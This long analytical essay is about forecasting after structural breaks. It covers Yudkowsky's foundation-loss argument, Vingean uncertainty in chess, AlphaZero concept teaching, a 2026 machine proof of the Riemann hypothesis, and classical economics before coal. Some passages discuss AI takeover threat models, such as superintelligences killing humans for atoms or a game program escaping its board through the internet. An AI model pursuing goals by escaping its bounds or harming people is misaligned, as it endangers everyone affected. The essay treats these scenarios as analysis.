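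### Does a belief fail when its cause disappears?

The step in Yudkowsky's argument that most needs checking is the inference that an assumption will fail once its cause is gone. This is true only when the assumption depends on the cause continuing. Everyday physics and competition are causes of this kind. Burglary, for example, stops when there is nothing to steal. Evolution's effects, however, can outlast it. It made people fond of sugar and wary of strangers, and they would still have both traits the day after it stopped.

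Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and accepted it. He agreed that we are "causally insulated" from evolution, and added that people could also separate themselves from physics by moving into a simulated world, and from game theory by forming an insulated society. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that even a minor change to one foundation would grow as it moved up through the higher levels, until it did as much damage as losing the foundation completely. For example, modern medicine has greatly changed which children live long enough to become parents, but people still fall in love and get jealous.

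Something must therefore undo what evolution has already made, and Yudkowsky thought intelligence would. He asked what would become of hope and fear in a mind that knew the exact probability of every statement, or of pain in a mind that knew when the pain would stop and what to do about it. In his view, emotions guide us only because no other part of the mind does the same job more efficiently. He predicted that as a mind grew more intelligent, its old fears would fade, including the fear of changing itself, and it would then rebuild itself from scratch. This prediction about what more intelligent minds would want depends on his theory of goals.

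If whatever made an assumption true disappears, we lose our reason to believe it, but it may still be true for another reason. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky mentions that the freely rotating wheel has evolved on three known occasions, including once in a molecule that we share with bacteria. Humans invented the wheel without copying any of these. A superintelligence that rebuilt the world from nothing might also need wheels.

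Yudkowsky's 1998 argument allows for this, since it makes an exception for anything the builder would have invented anyway. The conclusion depends on how much of ordinary life that exception covers, and Yudkowsky offered no way to estimate it. His claim that almost nothing would survive assumes that the builder would have invented almost none of it.

### What the argument assumes

Foundation loss directly threatens two of the four layers of common sense. Everyday facts about stones and tables depend on the physics of large objects, and social regularities depend on all three foundations. Logic and arithmetic do not depend on any of them. Evolution may explain why people can count, but it does not determine what numbers add up to. The blank-slate test presupposes logic, because nobody can explain an argument to a mind that accepts no inferences.

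Much of our knowledge of which means achieve which ends would disappear along with everyday physics, but Yudkowsky relies throughout on the general principle that an agent does what serves its goals. A basketball is wasteful only to an agent that would rather have the computing power its matter could provide. If superintelligences had no use for more computing power, or did not care about efficiency, they would have no reason to take the basketball apart.

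Yudkowsky treated this as an open question. He asked whether superintelligences would still care about efficiency and need atoms, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade us by force. He thought that if they needed atoms and did not value us, they would kill us. If they valued us but would not force us to change, we would stay as we were until we chose to grow up. If they neither needed atoms nor valued us, they might leave us alone. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and said that the arguments changed every month. Yet in the next part of the essay he listed wasteful everyday physics among the foundations that "will definitely be eliminated". This conflicts with his first question, because if superintelligences might not care about efficiency, everyday physics might survive.

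Using means-end reasoning to argue that other parts of common sense would fail is not circular, but it limits the conclusion. Yudkowsky ended by writing "The Singularity is beyond our comprehension", although he had just restricted this claim to the new minds' internal processes and said that it might not cover their goals. He had also just used common sense to reduce humanity's fate to three questions. This is a very limited forecast, but someone who knew the answers would know whether to expect to survive.

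### What Yudkowsky later rejected

Yudkowsky's 1998 theory of goals did not last. He believed then that moral questions have true answers, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them and act on them. He thought a goal that people had merely programmed into a machine would have nothing to support it, so it would disappear as the machine improved itself. He gave an 85 per cent chance that this was certain to happen beyond some level of intelligence. The last of his sixteen barriers was that superintelligences might keep arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that humans had given them, and he rated it "very slightly plausible".

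Ten years later he explained in a series of autobiographical posts why he had been wrong. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) reconstructs the reasoning of "Eliezer1997", as he calls his younger self. If life has no meaning, then every outcome has a value of zero and no choice is better than another, so that possibility doesn't affect any decision. People can therefore act as though life has a meaning, and should build a superintelligence to find out what it is. The older Yudkowsky objects that this treats value as a substance that things contain. The possibility that every outcome is worth 100 would be just as irrelevant to decisions as the possibility that every outcome is worth zero. He had also assumed, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what it "should" do would necessarily do it, and that this "should" meant what people mean by "right".

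In the same post, Yudkowsky describes another mistake, which is closer to the question of what we can foresee. When he was younger, he observed that nobody had explained consciousness, existence or morality in 2,500 years of philosophy. The problems looked too simple to have complicated solutions, so he decided that the solutions must lie "outside human concept-space" and that only a superintelligence could find them. He later commented, "Confusion exists in the mind, not in the reality". A question may have quite an ordinary answer even when someone cannot see how to find it. The same warning applies to his claim that the singularity is beyond comprehension, although he does not mention foundation loss in the post.

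*My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes what changed his mind. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and was also trying to write a science fiction story about a mindless physical effect that allowed only certain outcomes. From these three examples, he arrived at the general idea of an optimization process, which is anything that steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities. A mind of this kind needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a ranking of the outcomes. With a different ranking, the same machinery would steer towards something else, and no part of it would search for the true morality.

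Yudkowsky realized that his 1997 AI design would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use, and wiped out humanity for nothing. He was embarrassed to have missed this for six years.

In 1998, Yudkowsky argued that human feelings and institutions would inevitably disappear because any superior mind would see that nothing justified them. The newer view that a superintelligence can have any goal weakens this argument, since one possible goal is to preserve those feelings and institutions. What survives would then depend on the superintelligence's goals.

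Yudkowsky kept his warning against human assumptions and made it stricter. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* he wrote that one AI design could differ more from another than a human being does from a petunia. Even among minds whose designs fit into a trillion bits, there are two to the trillionth power possible designs, and a single exception makes a statement about all minds false. His old claim that superior minds would drop their arbitrary goals was almost a statement about all minds. He now advised people to work out what a particular mind would do from how it is made. The advice is demanding, but it assumes that people can reason about minds very unlike their own.

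This later approach depends mostly on means-end reasoning, and a commenter called Roko doubted that such reasoning could support it. In the discussion under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Roko pointed out that the standard theory of rational choice assumes a fixed set of possible states of the world and a fixed language for describing them. A mind that became more intelligent would soon outgrow both. For instance, somebody who gave a machine the goal of protecting people would be relying on it to keep dividing the world into people and other things. So conceptual change could affect even goals. Yudkowsky maintained that "the insight is the insight", though he granted that some goals, such as preserving people's self-determination, are hard to express in the theory.

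### Shanahan on distorted forecasts

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, also worried about human assumptions, and started with one that Yudkowsky does not name among his foundations. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) asks whether we can say anything intelligible about a mind superior to ours "that is not distorted by our own system of values and concepts". Films and novels mostly portray either a benevolent machine or a psychopathic one. Shanahan thinks both are stereotypes that owe a lot to modern western society. The psychopathic machine, for example, looks down on humans and sees them as competitors.

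Shanahan is most suspicious of the concept of the self. Any creature that can distinguish how things seem from how they are can wonder whether everything it perceives is an illusion. The philosopher René Descartes found that he could not doubt his own thinking, and concluded "I think, therefore I am". According to Shanahan, this leads to the idea of a self that is cut off from the world, and then to endless puzzles about mind and body. He believes that the idea is built into human brains because they evolved to keep individual organisms alive. Foundation loss would remove this kind of assumption.

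To imagine minds without it, Shanahan adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell about intelligent creatures that often split in two, as amoebas do, and merge. Shanahan doubts that a creature could think clearly if it kept splitting and merging mid-thought, so he gives his creatures quiet periods in between. They could do science and even share Descartes's doubt, but they would more naturally conclude "there is thought" than "I think". Such creatures would be easier to build in software, where memories can be split and joined, than to evolve. Shanahan notes that Vinge asked about such merging selves in 1993 but left the question unanswered.

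Shanahan suggests that a mind with no attachment to a separate self might not want to reproduce or improve itself. If so, it would not build a successor, and the intelligence explosion would end soon after it began, contrary to the usual forecast. He acknowledges that the explosion might be over before any mind reached this state.

It is less clear that Shanahan has avoided the distortion he warns about. He raises this objection himself, and replies that there may be fewer kinds of possible mind than Yudkowsky supposes. Perhaps, he suggests, only a system that combines a vast number of parallel processes into a single whole can be truly inventive. It would be natural to call such a system conscious and capable of suffering. If it could also reflect, it would want to be free of suffering, and so would try to leave the separate self behind. Nearly every step of this argument is speculative,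 and it ends in something very like Zen enlightenment (the "satori" of his title), which is a human idea. Shanahan says that he is not making empirical predictions, and that we do not know whether we have the concepts to understand all the alternatives.

A concept can have a human origin without being misleading, as arithmetic does. Shanahan's case against the concept of the self is stronger than an argument from human origin, because he describes in some detail a creature to which the concept would not apply and shows which forecast depends on the concept. People can test other assumptions this way without being superintelligent, but only the assumptions they think to question.

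## Chess programs and machine proofs

Chess programs have been stronger than any human player since the late 1990s, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess players cannot predict these programs' moves, but they are rarely wrong about who will win.

### Moves and results

Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue, so a weaker player must sometimes be wrong or unsure about its next move. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI, limits this to games too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the basic strategy plays perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them.

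Like everyone else, Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves. They had to give up that ability to build a program that outplayed them. A reader objected in a comment on the article that a person could still work through all of the program's calculations on paper, much as Sullivan had said he could emulate a computer, but the answer would arrive long after the game was over.

The programmers did know that Deep Blue would try to win and that it was good at winning. Arbital calls the resulting state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*. As we become more confident of a program's strength, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win.

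Chess players can put a number on the second part. A player's Elo rating goes up and down with results, and the difference between two ratings gives an expected score. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For equal players D is 0, so E is ½. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a gap of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, and E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' scores by ten. The expected score is an average and not the chance of winning: a player could score 0.91 with 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or with 82 wins and 18 draws.

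Somebody who knows nothing about chess can make this forecast from the two players' ratings, without any insight into how the stronger player thinks. But ratings are calculated from the results of earlier games, and nobody has such results for a superintelligence.

The formula is also of little use when two programs have the same rating, because each then has an expected score of one half, however far above us they both are. A spectator cannot predict the moves or the winner. If several superintelligences competed on equal terms, people would be in much the same position, although they could still be fairly sure that the winner would not be human.

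### An opponent that copies your forecast

Someone who can't predict the moves of a game may still be able to predict its result, as an example in *Vingean uncertainty* shows. The "event horizon" school reasons about the future roughly as if this were impossible.

Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and on each turn you assign a probability to each of its legal moves. If there are twenty legal moves and you know nothing about chess, you can give each one 5 per cent. This forecast is not very informative, but it isn't overconfident. Imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using the probabilities you assigned to Deep Blue's. In any position, your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and, if you play at all well, to beat RandomBlue.

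For example, suppose you know enough chess to give Deep Blue a 90 per cent chance of playing a move that looks sound and a 10 per cent chance of playing one that looks like a blunder but may be better than you realise. In a game of forty moves, the chance that RandomBlue plays at least one apparent blunder is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5 per cent, and most of its apparent blunders will be real ones. Deep Blue may play strange moves just as often, but only when its calculations favour them. A surprising move should therefore make you expect an earlier win against RandomBlue but an earlier loss against Deep Blue.

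Holding both forecasts is odd. The chance of a whole game is the product of the chances of its moves, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power who held your probabilities for every position would have to expect the same result against both opponents. People can't do that multiplication for every possible game. They know that Deep Blue picks the move it rates highest and that its ratings are better than theirs, but they can't turn this into the right probability for each move. They forecast the result directly from this knowledge, without first forecasting the moves.

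The example therefore shows that we can sometimes know what will happen even when we cannot know what the program will do. But chess is a very tidy setting, where the rules stay fixed, everybody knows the goal and nothing off the board matters.

### What remains without the board

Knowing a player's goal lets us predict only what the goal covers. We can predict that Deep Blue will win without knowing where its bishops will end up. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, point out that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, was never rewarded in training for winning quickly. Grandmasters with a better position often simplify the game to finish it sooner, while AlphaZero sometimes chooses a slow win. Its goal therefore gave good grounds for predicting that it would win, but not that it would win quickly. Similarly,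 the forecast that a superintelligence will reach its goals helps us predict what happens to marriage only if its goals involve marriage or marriages get in its way.

When the goal is unknown, *Vingean uncertainty* suggests looking at the means. If we found a huge alien machine, we might guess that its superconducting cables were meant to carry power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. Since nearly any ambitious project needs energy, we might also expect a superintelligence to collect some. This reasoning is useful but limited, because the person looking at the cables has the finished machine in front of them and recognizes the cables because humans already make such things.

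The rules of chess guarantee that winning is possible, but a forecaster who doesn't know the rules that apply can't tell which goals are within anyone's reach. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a scheme for running river water over the walls, but they wouldn't recognize a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because it works by physics they didn't know. They could still have predicted that a far more knowledgeable builder who wanted a cool house would get one. It would have been much harder for them to guess that the same builder could cure leprosy but still couldn't turn lead into gold at a profit.

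Finally, a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Yudkowsky adds that a perfect noughts-and-crosses program can only draw, unless it turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. Every computer is part of the wider world, where the possible moves are endless. If a program's goal is known, having more options may even make the result easier to predict, because the program is harder to stop. Forecasts about a superintelligence therefore depend above all on knowing its goal, and confidence in its ability is of little use without that knowledge.

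### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Hanson claimed in 1998 that even if superior minds used new concepts, somebody could explain them to us. AlphaZero lets us test a small version of this claim, since it plays chess better than any human and was trained without any human games.

AlphaZero nevertheless discovered much of what people already knew about chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts could be read from the program's internal activity. In his argument about foundation loss, Yudkowsky had made an exception for anything a builder starting from nothing would invent anyway, and in chess that exception turned out to be large. But AlphaZero and human players were solving the same problem under the same rules, and a superintelligence and a human society might not be.

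In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and her colleagues describe their search for concepts encoded in AlphaZero that people did not know. AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along the lines it rejected, and treated each one as a possible concept. They focused on positions where two versions of the program chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which by the Elo formula gives it an expected score of about 0.61 against the weaker one.

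To find which of these patterns were useful for teaching, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves, trained it on examples of one concept, and checked whether it improved on new examples. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games could describe those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

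The pupils were four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred play in those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. Nobody told them in words what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

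| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle shows the kind of idea they were learning. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a very bad trade, and come out ahead. If the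 pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the idea "clever". The same player's score on puzzles for this concept rose from none out of four to two out of four.

The evidence is suggestive but thin, because the study had only four players and no comparison group that tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. But the scores may also understate what the players noticed, since, according to the 2023 version of the study, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

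Even if we accept the result, it supports only part of Hanson's claim. He expected explanations, but the researchers taught the grandmasters with examples. They also tried to describe the concepts in English, and warned that their descriptions might miss a good deal. They had chosen concepts that were easy to teach to another program, so we can't tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The grandmasters were also about as well prepared to learn these concepts as people can be.

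### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros, the points where the function equals zero, govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

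Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. He did not publish a paper, explaining that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics surrounding the argument. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of an ordinary write-up at 60,000 pages, which would take about eight years to read at twenty pages a day.

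People could verify the proof much faster than that. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Lean's main library, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. Two of these programs have themselves been proved, based on standard set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

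The proof soon became shorter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Their edition for human readers has 300,000 lines, so the shortest version is not the easiest to follow.

Mathematicians do understand the outline of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two familiar steps. A zero to the right of the critical line would push certain sums over the prime numbers above a limit. The hard estimate shows that the sums stay below that limit over whole ranges of numbers, as far out as one likes. So there are no zeros on the right, and a known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros on the left.

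The estimate is the part that people can't yet explain. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems. It reduces the estimate to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) derives the hypothesis briefly but also does not derive the key arithmetic bound. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, told a reporter, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026).

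As with the chess games, anyone who expected an AI to prove the hypothesis could predict the proof's last line but not its steps. The last line was predictable because mathematicians had written down the goal more than 160 years earlier and Lean's rules were fixed. According to Fukui, even Alpöge was struck by one of the steps, a chain of constructions whose length grows with the square root of the range of numbers under study. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished its human opponent and the commentators.

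It is too early to treat the proof as an example of Yudkowsky's complexity barrier, a process too complex for a human brain to take in. The proof shrank by more than 99 per cent in five days, so most of its original length was unnecessary. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) also reports that an AI proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October 2026, and that human experts worked through that proof and understood it.

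Time may be a bigger obstacle to understanding machine proofs than difficulty. In the same month, OpenAI, another AI company, released solutions to hundreds of other open problems. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao asked colleagues to care less about being first to a proof and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding better arguments for them. If machines keep producing proofs faster than people can digest them, most new ideas will go unexplained, even if Hanson is right that each one is explainable.

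### Knowing that and knowing why

Anyone who trusts the checks now knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede say this misses the point of a proof, which they think should contain ideas that people can grasp and pass on, and give each of them a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Fukui's account answers part of this objection. Anyone with a computer can repeat the checks, so belief doesn't have to rest on a referee's word, though it does rest on the checking program and the definitions in the formal statement. But repeating the checks doesn't help anyone understand why the theorem is true.

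In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to a finite set of cases, too many to check by hand, and used a computer to check them. A person could then know that four colours were enough without being able to hold the whole proof in mind.

Mathematicians can make a lot of progress by knowing that a statement is true, even without understanding why. They have already shown that many other results follow from the Riemann hypothesis. If a machine proved the hypothesis, those results would also be proved, even if nobody understood the machine's proof, and the hypothesis could not later become false.

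Forecasts about the world have no such protection. Suppose that a chess program scores 0.99 against grandmasters, and the organizers announce that from tomorrow pawns may also move backwards. If the program's skill comes from millions of practice games under the old rules, it will probably play badly for a while. If it works out each move from whatever rules it is given, it will probably keep winning. Both kinds of program could have the same rating before the change, so a spectator needs to know why the program wins to make a reasonable guess about what will happen.

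## How the classical economists misjudged the Industrial Revolution

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, who founded classical economics, lived through the early Industrial Revolution in Britain and expected economic growth to end. Smith published his main work in 1776, Malthus in 1798 and Ricardo in 1817. All three thought that a growing country must eventually reach a "stationary state", in which wages and profits are low and neither wealth nor population increases. Their theory failed for Britain in their own lifetimes, although the historian Wrigley (2010), in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, thinks it explains very well why growth had always stopped before.

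### Why growth had to stop

Production needs labour, capital and land. People can have more children and save more capital, but the supply of land is fixed. In Smith's day nearly everything came from the land, including food, wool, leather, timber, and the wood and charcoal that heated furnaces and kilns. Making more cloth required more sheep, which took up fields that could have grown wheat. So as the economy grew, farmers had to move onto poorer soil or work the good soil harder. Either way, each extra worker added less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns.

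Smith wrote that once a country had acquired its "full complement of riches", so many people would compete for work that wages would be barely enough to maintain the number of labourers. Profits would also be as low as they could go, because so much capital would be competing for customers.

Ricardo illustrated the process with invented figures in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Ten men on good land grow 180 quarters of wheat a year (a quarter is an old measure of grain), which sell at £4 each for £720. As the population grows, farmers turn to worse land, where another ten men grow only 170 quarters, then 160. The price rises until the crop from the worst land in use also sells for £720. Farmers on better land gain nothing from the higher price, because their landlords take the extra revenue as rent. Every farmer with ten men is therefore left with £720 to divide between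 wages and profit.

Each labourer needs three quarters of wheat a year and £12 worth of other goods. If wheat costs p pounds a quarter, his wage is 12 + 3p, and the farmer keeps

profit = 720 − 10 × (12 + 3p) = 600 − 30p

When wheat costs £4 a quarter, the profit is £480. By the time the worst land yields only 140 quarters, wheat costs about £5 2s. 10d. and the profit is about £446. At £20 a quarter, there is no profit, and the landlord gets 144 of the 180 quarters grown on the best land. Ricardo thought that people would stop investing long before then, because nobody saves for almost no return.

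Ricardo wrote that better machinery and discoveries in farming check the fall in profits "at repeated intervals". But he treated these inventions as interruptions to a natural tendency, and his reasoning doesn't determine how often they come. If they came quickly enough, the price of wheat would fall and the same equation would give rising profits.

Higher wages would not help labourers for long either. When wages rise, people marry earlier and fewer die young, so more workers soon compete for jobs. Ricardo expected this to "speedily reduce the labourers to their usual consumption". The three economists knew that England had grown much richer over the previous two centuries. But according to *The classical economists* (2016), a chapter in a later book by Wrigley, they saw no reason why most people should be better off at the end of an expansion than at the beginning.

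### Malthus's arithmetic

Malthus illustrated the problem in 1798 with an example reprinted in *Sources for Western Society*. He put Britain's population at about seven million and supposed that the country grew just enough food for them. Unchecked, the population would double every 25 years. He granted that food could also double in the first 25 years, but after that it would increase only by enough to feed another seven million people every 25 years.

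| Years from the start | Population (millions) | People the food can support (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

In Malthus's calculation, Britain's population grows sixteenfold in a century, to 112 million, while food grows only fivefold, which leaves 77 million people with nothing to eat. He meant that something would have to keep the population from growing that large, and in 1798 he thought that among the poor it was mainly early death. He had noticed that labourers' sons who looked fourteen or fifteen were often eighteen or nineteen.

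Malthus's argument holds even if food grows by a constant percentage rather than a fixed amount, as Wrigley points out, provided that the percentage is small. Wrigley doubts that any long-settled pre-industrial economy had kept its output growing by as much as 0.5 per cent a year, a rate at which output doubles in about 140 years. The population in Malthus's argument grows by about 2.8 per cent a year. Malthus therefore needed to assume only that people can multiply faster than harvests, and all previous experience supported that assumption.

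### What happened in Britain

Britain took its first census in 1801, three years after Malthus published his example. Vision of Britain's *Population and Rates of Increase* gives the population of England and Wales that year as 8,892,536, so even without Scotland, Britain had more people than Malthus had supposed. In 1901 England and Wales had 32,527,843 people, 3.7 times as many as in 1801. The coal figures below come from Wrigley for the earlier dates and from FRED's *Coal Production for United Kingdom* for 1900.

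| | About 1800 | About 1850 | About 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of England and Wales | 8.9 million | 17.9 million | 32.5 million |
| British coal output per year | 15 million tons | 74 million tons | 225 million tons |

According to classical theory, so much population growth should have brought wages back down. Instead, real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by about 80 per cent in the half-century after 1848. How much workers had gained before then is less certain, and people at the time argued about it fiercely. Ricardo also expected landlords to take most of the benefit of growth, but *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* points out that rents fell by half as a share of national income in the decades after he wrote.

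The Industrial Revolution was a structural break, but it didn't change the concepts used to describe the economy. Wages, rent and population meant much the same in 1900 as in 1800, so anyone can look up the figures and see how wrong the economists were.

The population also grew more slowly than the fivefold increase in food supply that Malthus had generously assumed. Until the early decades of the nineteenth century, England grew its own food, apart from crops that need a warmer climate. After that, it relied increasingly on imports. Trade gave the British the use of other countries' land, but it could not have supplied the energy for what they were now making.

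### From land to coal

Wrigley thinks historians have spent too much effort on how the Industrial Revolution began. Other countries had grown for a time, but their growth had always brought itself to a stop in roughly the way Ricardo described. He thinks the real puzzle is why this did not happen in nineteenth-century England, which he attributes to coal.

He calls the older economies "organic" because they got nearly all their energy from growing plants. Crops fed people and horses, and wood fuelled furnaces. Plants capture only 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them. Across the United Kingdom, this comes to about as much energy a year as 20 to 80 million tons of coal, and people could use only part of it. By 1900 British miners were digging up nearly three times the higher figure each year.

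Iron shows how tight the old limit was. Making one ton of bar iron took about 30 tons of dry wood. If trees had covered half of Britain, ironmasters could have made about 1.25 million tons a year without running down the forests. They were making that much pig iron with coal by the late 1830s, and ten million tons a year by the first decade of the twentieth century.

Coal comes from plants too, but those plants grew over millions of years, so miners could use their energy without taking land from farmers. Replacing the coal that England mined in 1800 with wood would have taken about 11 million acres of woodland, more than a third of the country.

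At first coal supplied only heat. It could bake bricks or boil salt, but it couldn't pull a cart, so the economy still needed horses and fodder to feed them. The steam engine ended this dependence, and the mines created the demand for it. Below about 90 to 150 feet, water usually came in faster than horses, windmills and waterwheels could pump it out. Without better pumps, coal mining would probably have run into diminishing returns, just as farming did. The first steam engines wasted nearly all the energy in their fuel, but fuel was cheap at a pithead. James Watt patented a much more economical engine in 1769, and steam power became common outside the mines only fifty years later.

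Wrigley argues that growth could not have continued without coal or something like it, but he does not claim that coal was sufficient on its own. He leaves aside the law, secure property and scientific progress, which other historians emphasize, and accepts that a full account would need them. His narrower claim is still enough to explain the economists' mistake. They correctly understood why growth had always stopped, but they thought its dependence on land was a law of nature, when it resulted from where people got their energy.

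### What failed and what survived

The rule that population rises with wages also failed, though more gradually. Deaths fell as living standards improved, as Malthus would have expected, but births fell as well. According to Vision of Britain's census report, births added 37.9 per cent to the population of England and Wales between 1871 and 1881, but only 31.6 per cent between 1891 and 1901. Real wages were rising, so under the old rule the birth rate should have risen too. People had changed how they responded to prosperity, the kind of change the economist Robert Lucas later warned forecasters about in his critique of economic policy models.

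The principle of diminishing returns still holds. If ten more men join the ten already working a field, with the same tools and seed, they will add less than the first ten did. But the principle applies only while the tools and seed stay the same, and both changed over the nineteenth century.

Economists kept using the principle and misjudging what would stay the same. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons warned that Britain could not keep expanding on a limited supply of coal and that "our motion must be reduced to rest". Coal had the same role in his argument as land had in Ricardo's. British coal output did peak, at 292 million tonnes in 1913, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019). Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in September 2024, but the country is far richer than it was in 1913 and gets most of its energy from other sources.

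Ricardo's theory of trade, now called comparative advantage, has lasted better. He supposed that a certain amount of cloth takes 100 Englishmen a year to make, and a certain amount of wine takes 120. In Portugal the cloth takes 90 men and the wine 80, so the Portuguese are better at both. If each country makes both goods, the work takes 390 men. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, 360 men can produce the same amounts, and the two countries can trade so that both gain.

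Comparative advantage requires only a difference in relative costs, so it holds for steam looms as well as hand looms. It does assume that workers and capital stay in their own countries, and it is of little use for forecasting. Someone who understood it perfectly in 1817 could have said that England and Portugal would gain from trading, but not what either would be selling in 1900. Like diminishing returns, it is a conditional statement close to arithmetic, and it outlasted the Industrial Revolution because it does not specify which conditions will hold.

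### Could anyone have done better?

Historians disagree about how much contemporaries noticed the Industrial Revolution. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* concludes that the classical economists "simply failed to understand the events that were occurring around them". Wrigley writes that the revolution was mostly imperceptible to contemporaries. In *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Mokyr calls the idea that they were unaware of it "simply and patently false". In 1814 the Scottish merchant Patrick Colquhoun wrote that nobody could contemplate the last thirty years of British manufacturing "without wonder and astonishment". Ricardo, one of the classical economists, added a chapter on how machines would affect employment to the third edition of his book.

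Mokyr is right that people noticed the machines. But he also accepts that in 1815 nobody could tell whether the progress was temporary or lasting, and the economists' forecast depended on that. Mokyr adds that Wrigley, in a work of 1994, also credited the economists with knowing about the new technology. That version of Wrigley's view hardly differs from Mokyr's, since the economists could see the inventions and still have theoretical reasons to think the gains would run out.

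The classical economists would not have discovered their mistake by looking at national income. Amatori and Colli estimate that income per head grew by only 0.2 to 0.5 per cent a year in the classic period of the Industrial Revolution. Over thirty years this adds up to between 6 and 16 per cent, which a war or a run of bad harvests could easily hide.

Farms provided better evidence, though historians pieced it together only much later. Between 1600 and 1800, England's population doubled from 4.2 to 8.7 million and the country still grew nearly all its own food, but the number of farm workers hardly changed. Each worker must have been feeding about twice as many people, when Ricardo's theory implied that each should be feeding fewer. Wrigley suggests that Ricardo might have modified his argument if he had known this. But evidence from Belgium might have made him more confident. Farmers there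 raised their yields per acre by a similar amount, but the number of workers grew faster than the harvest, so output per worker fell as the theory predicted.

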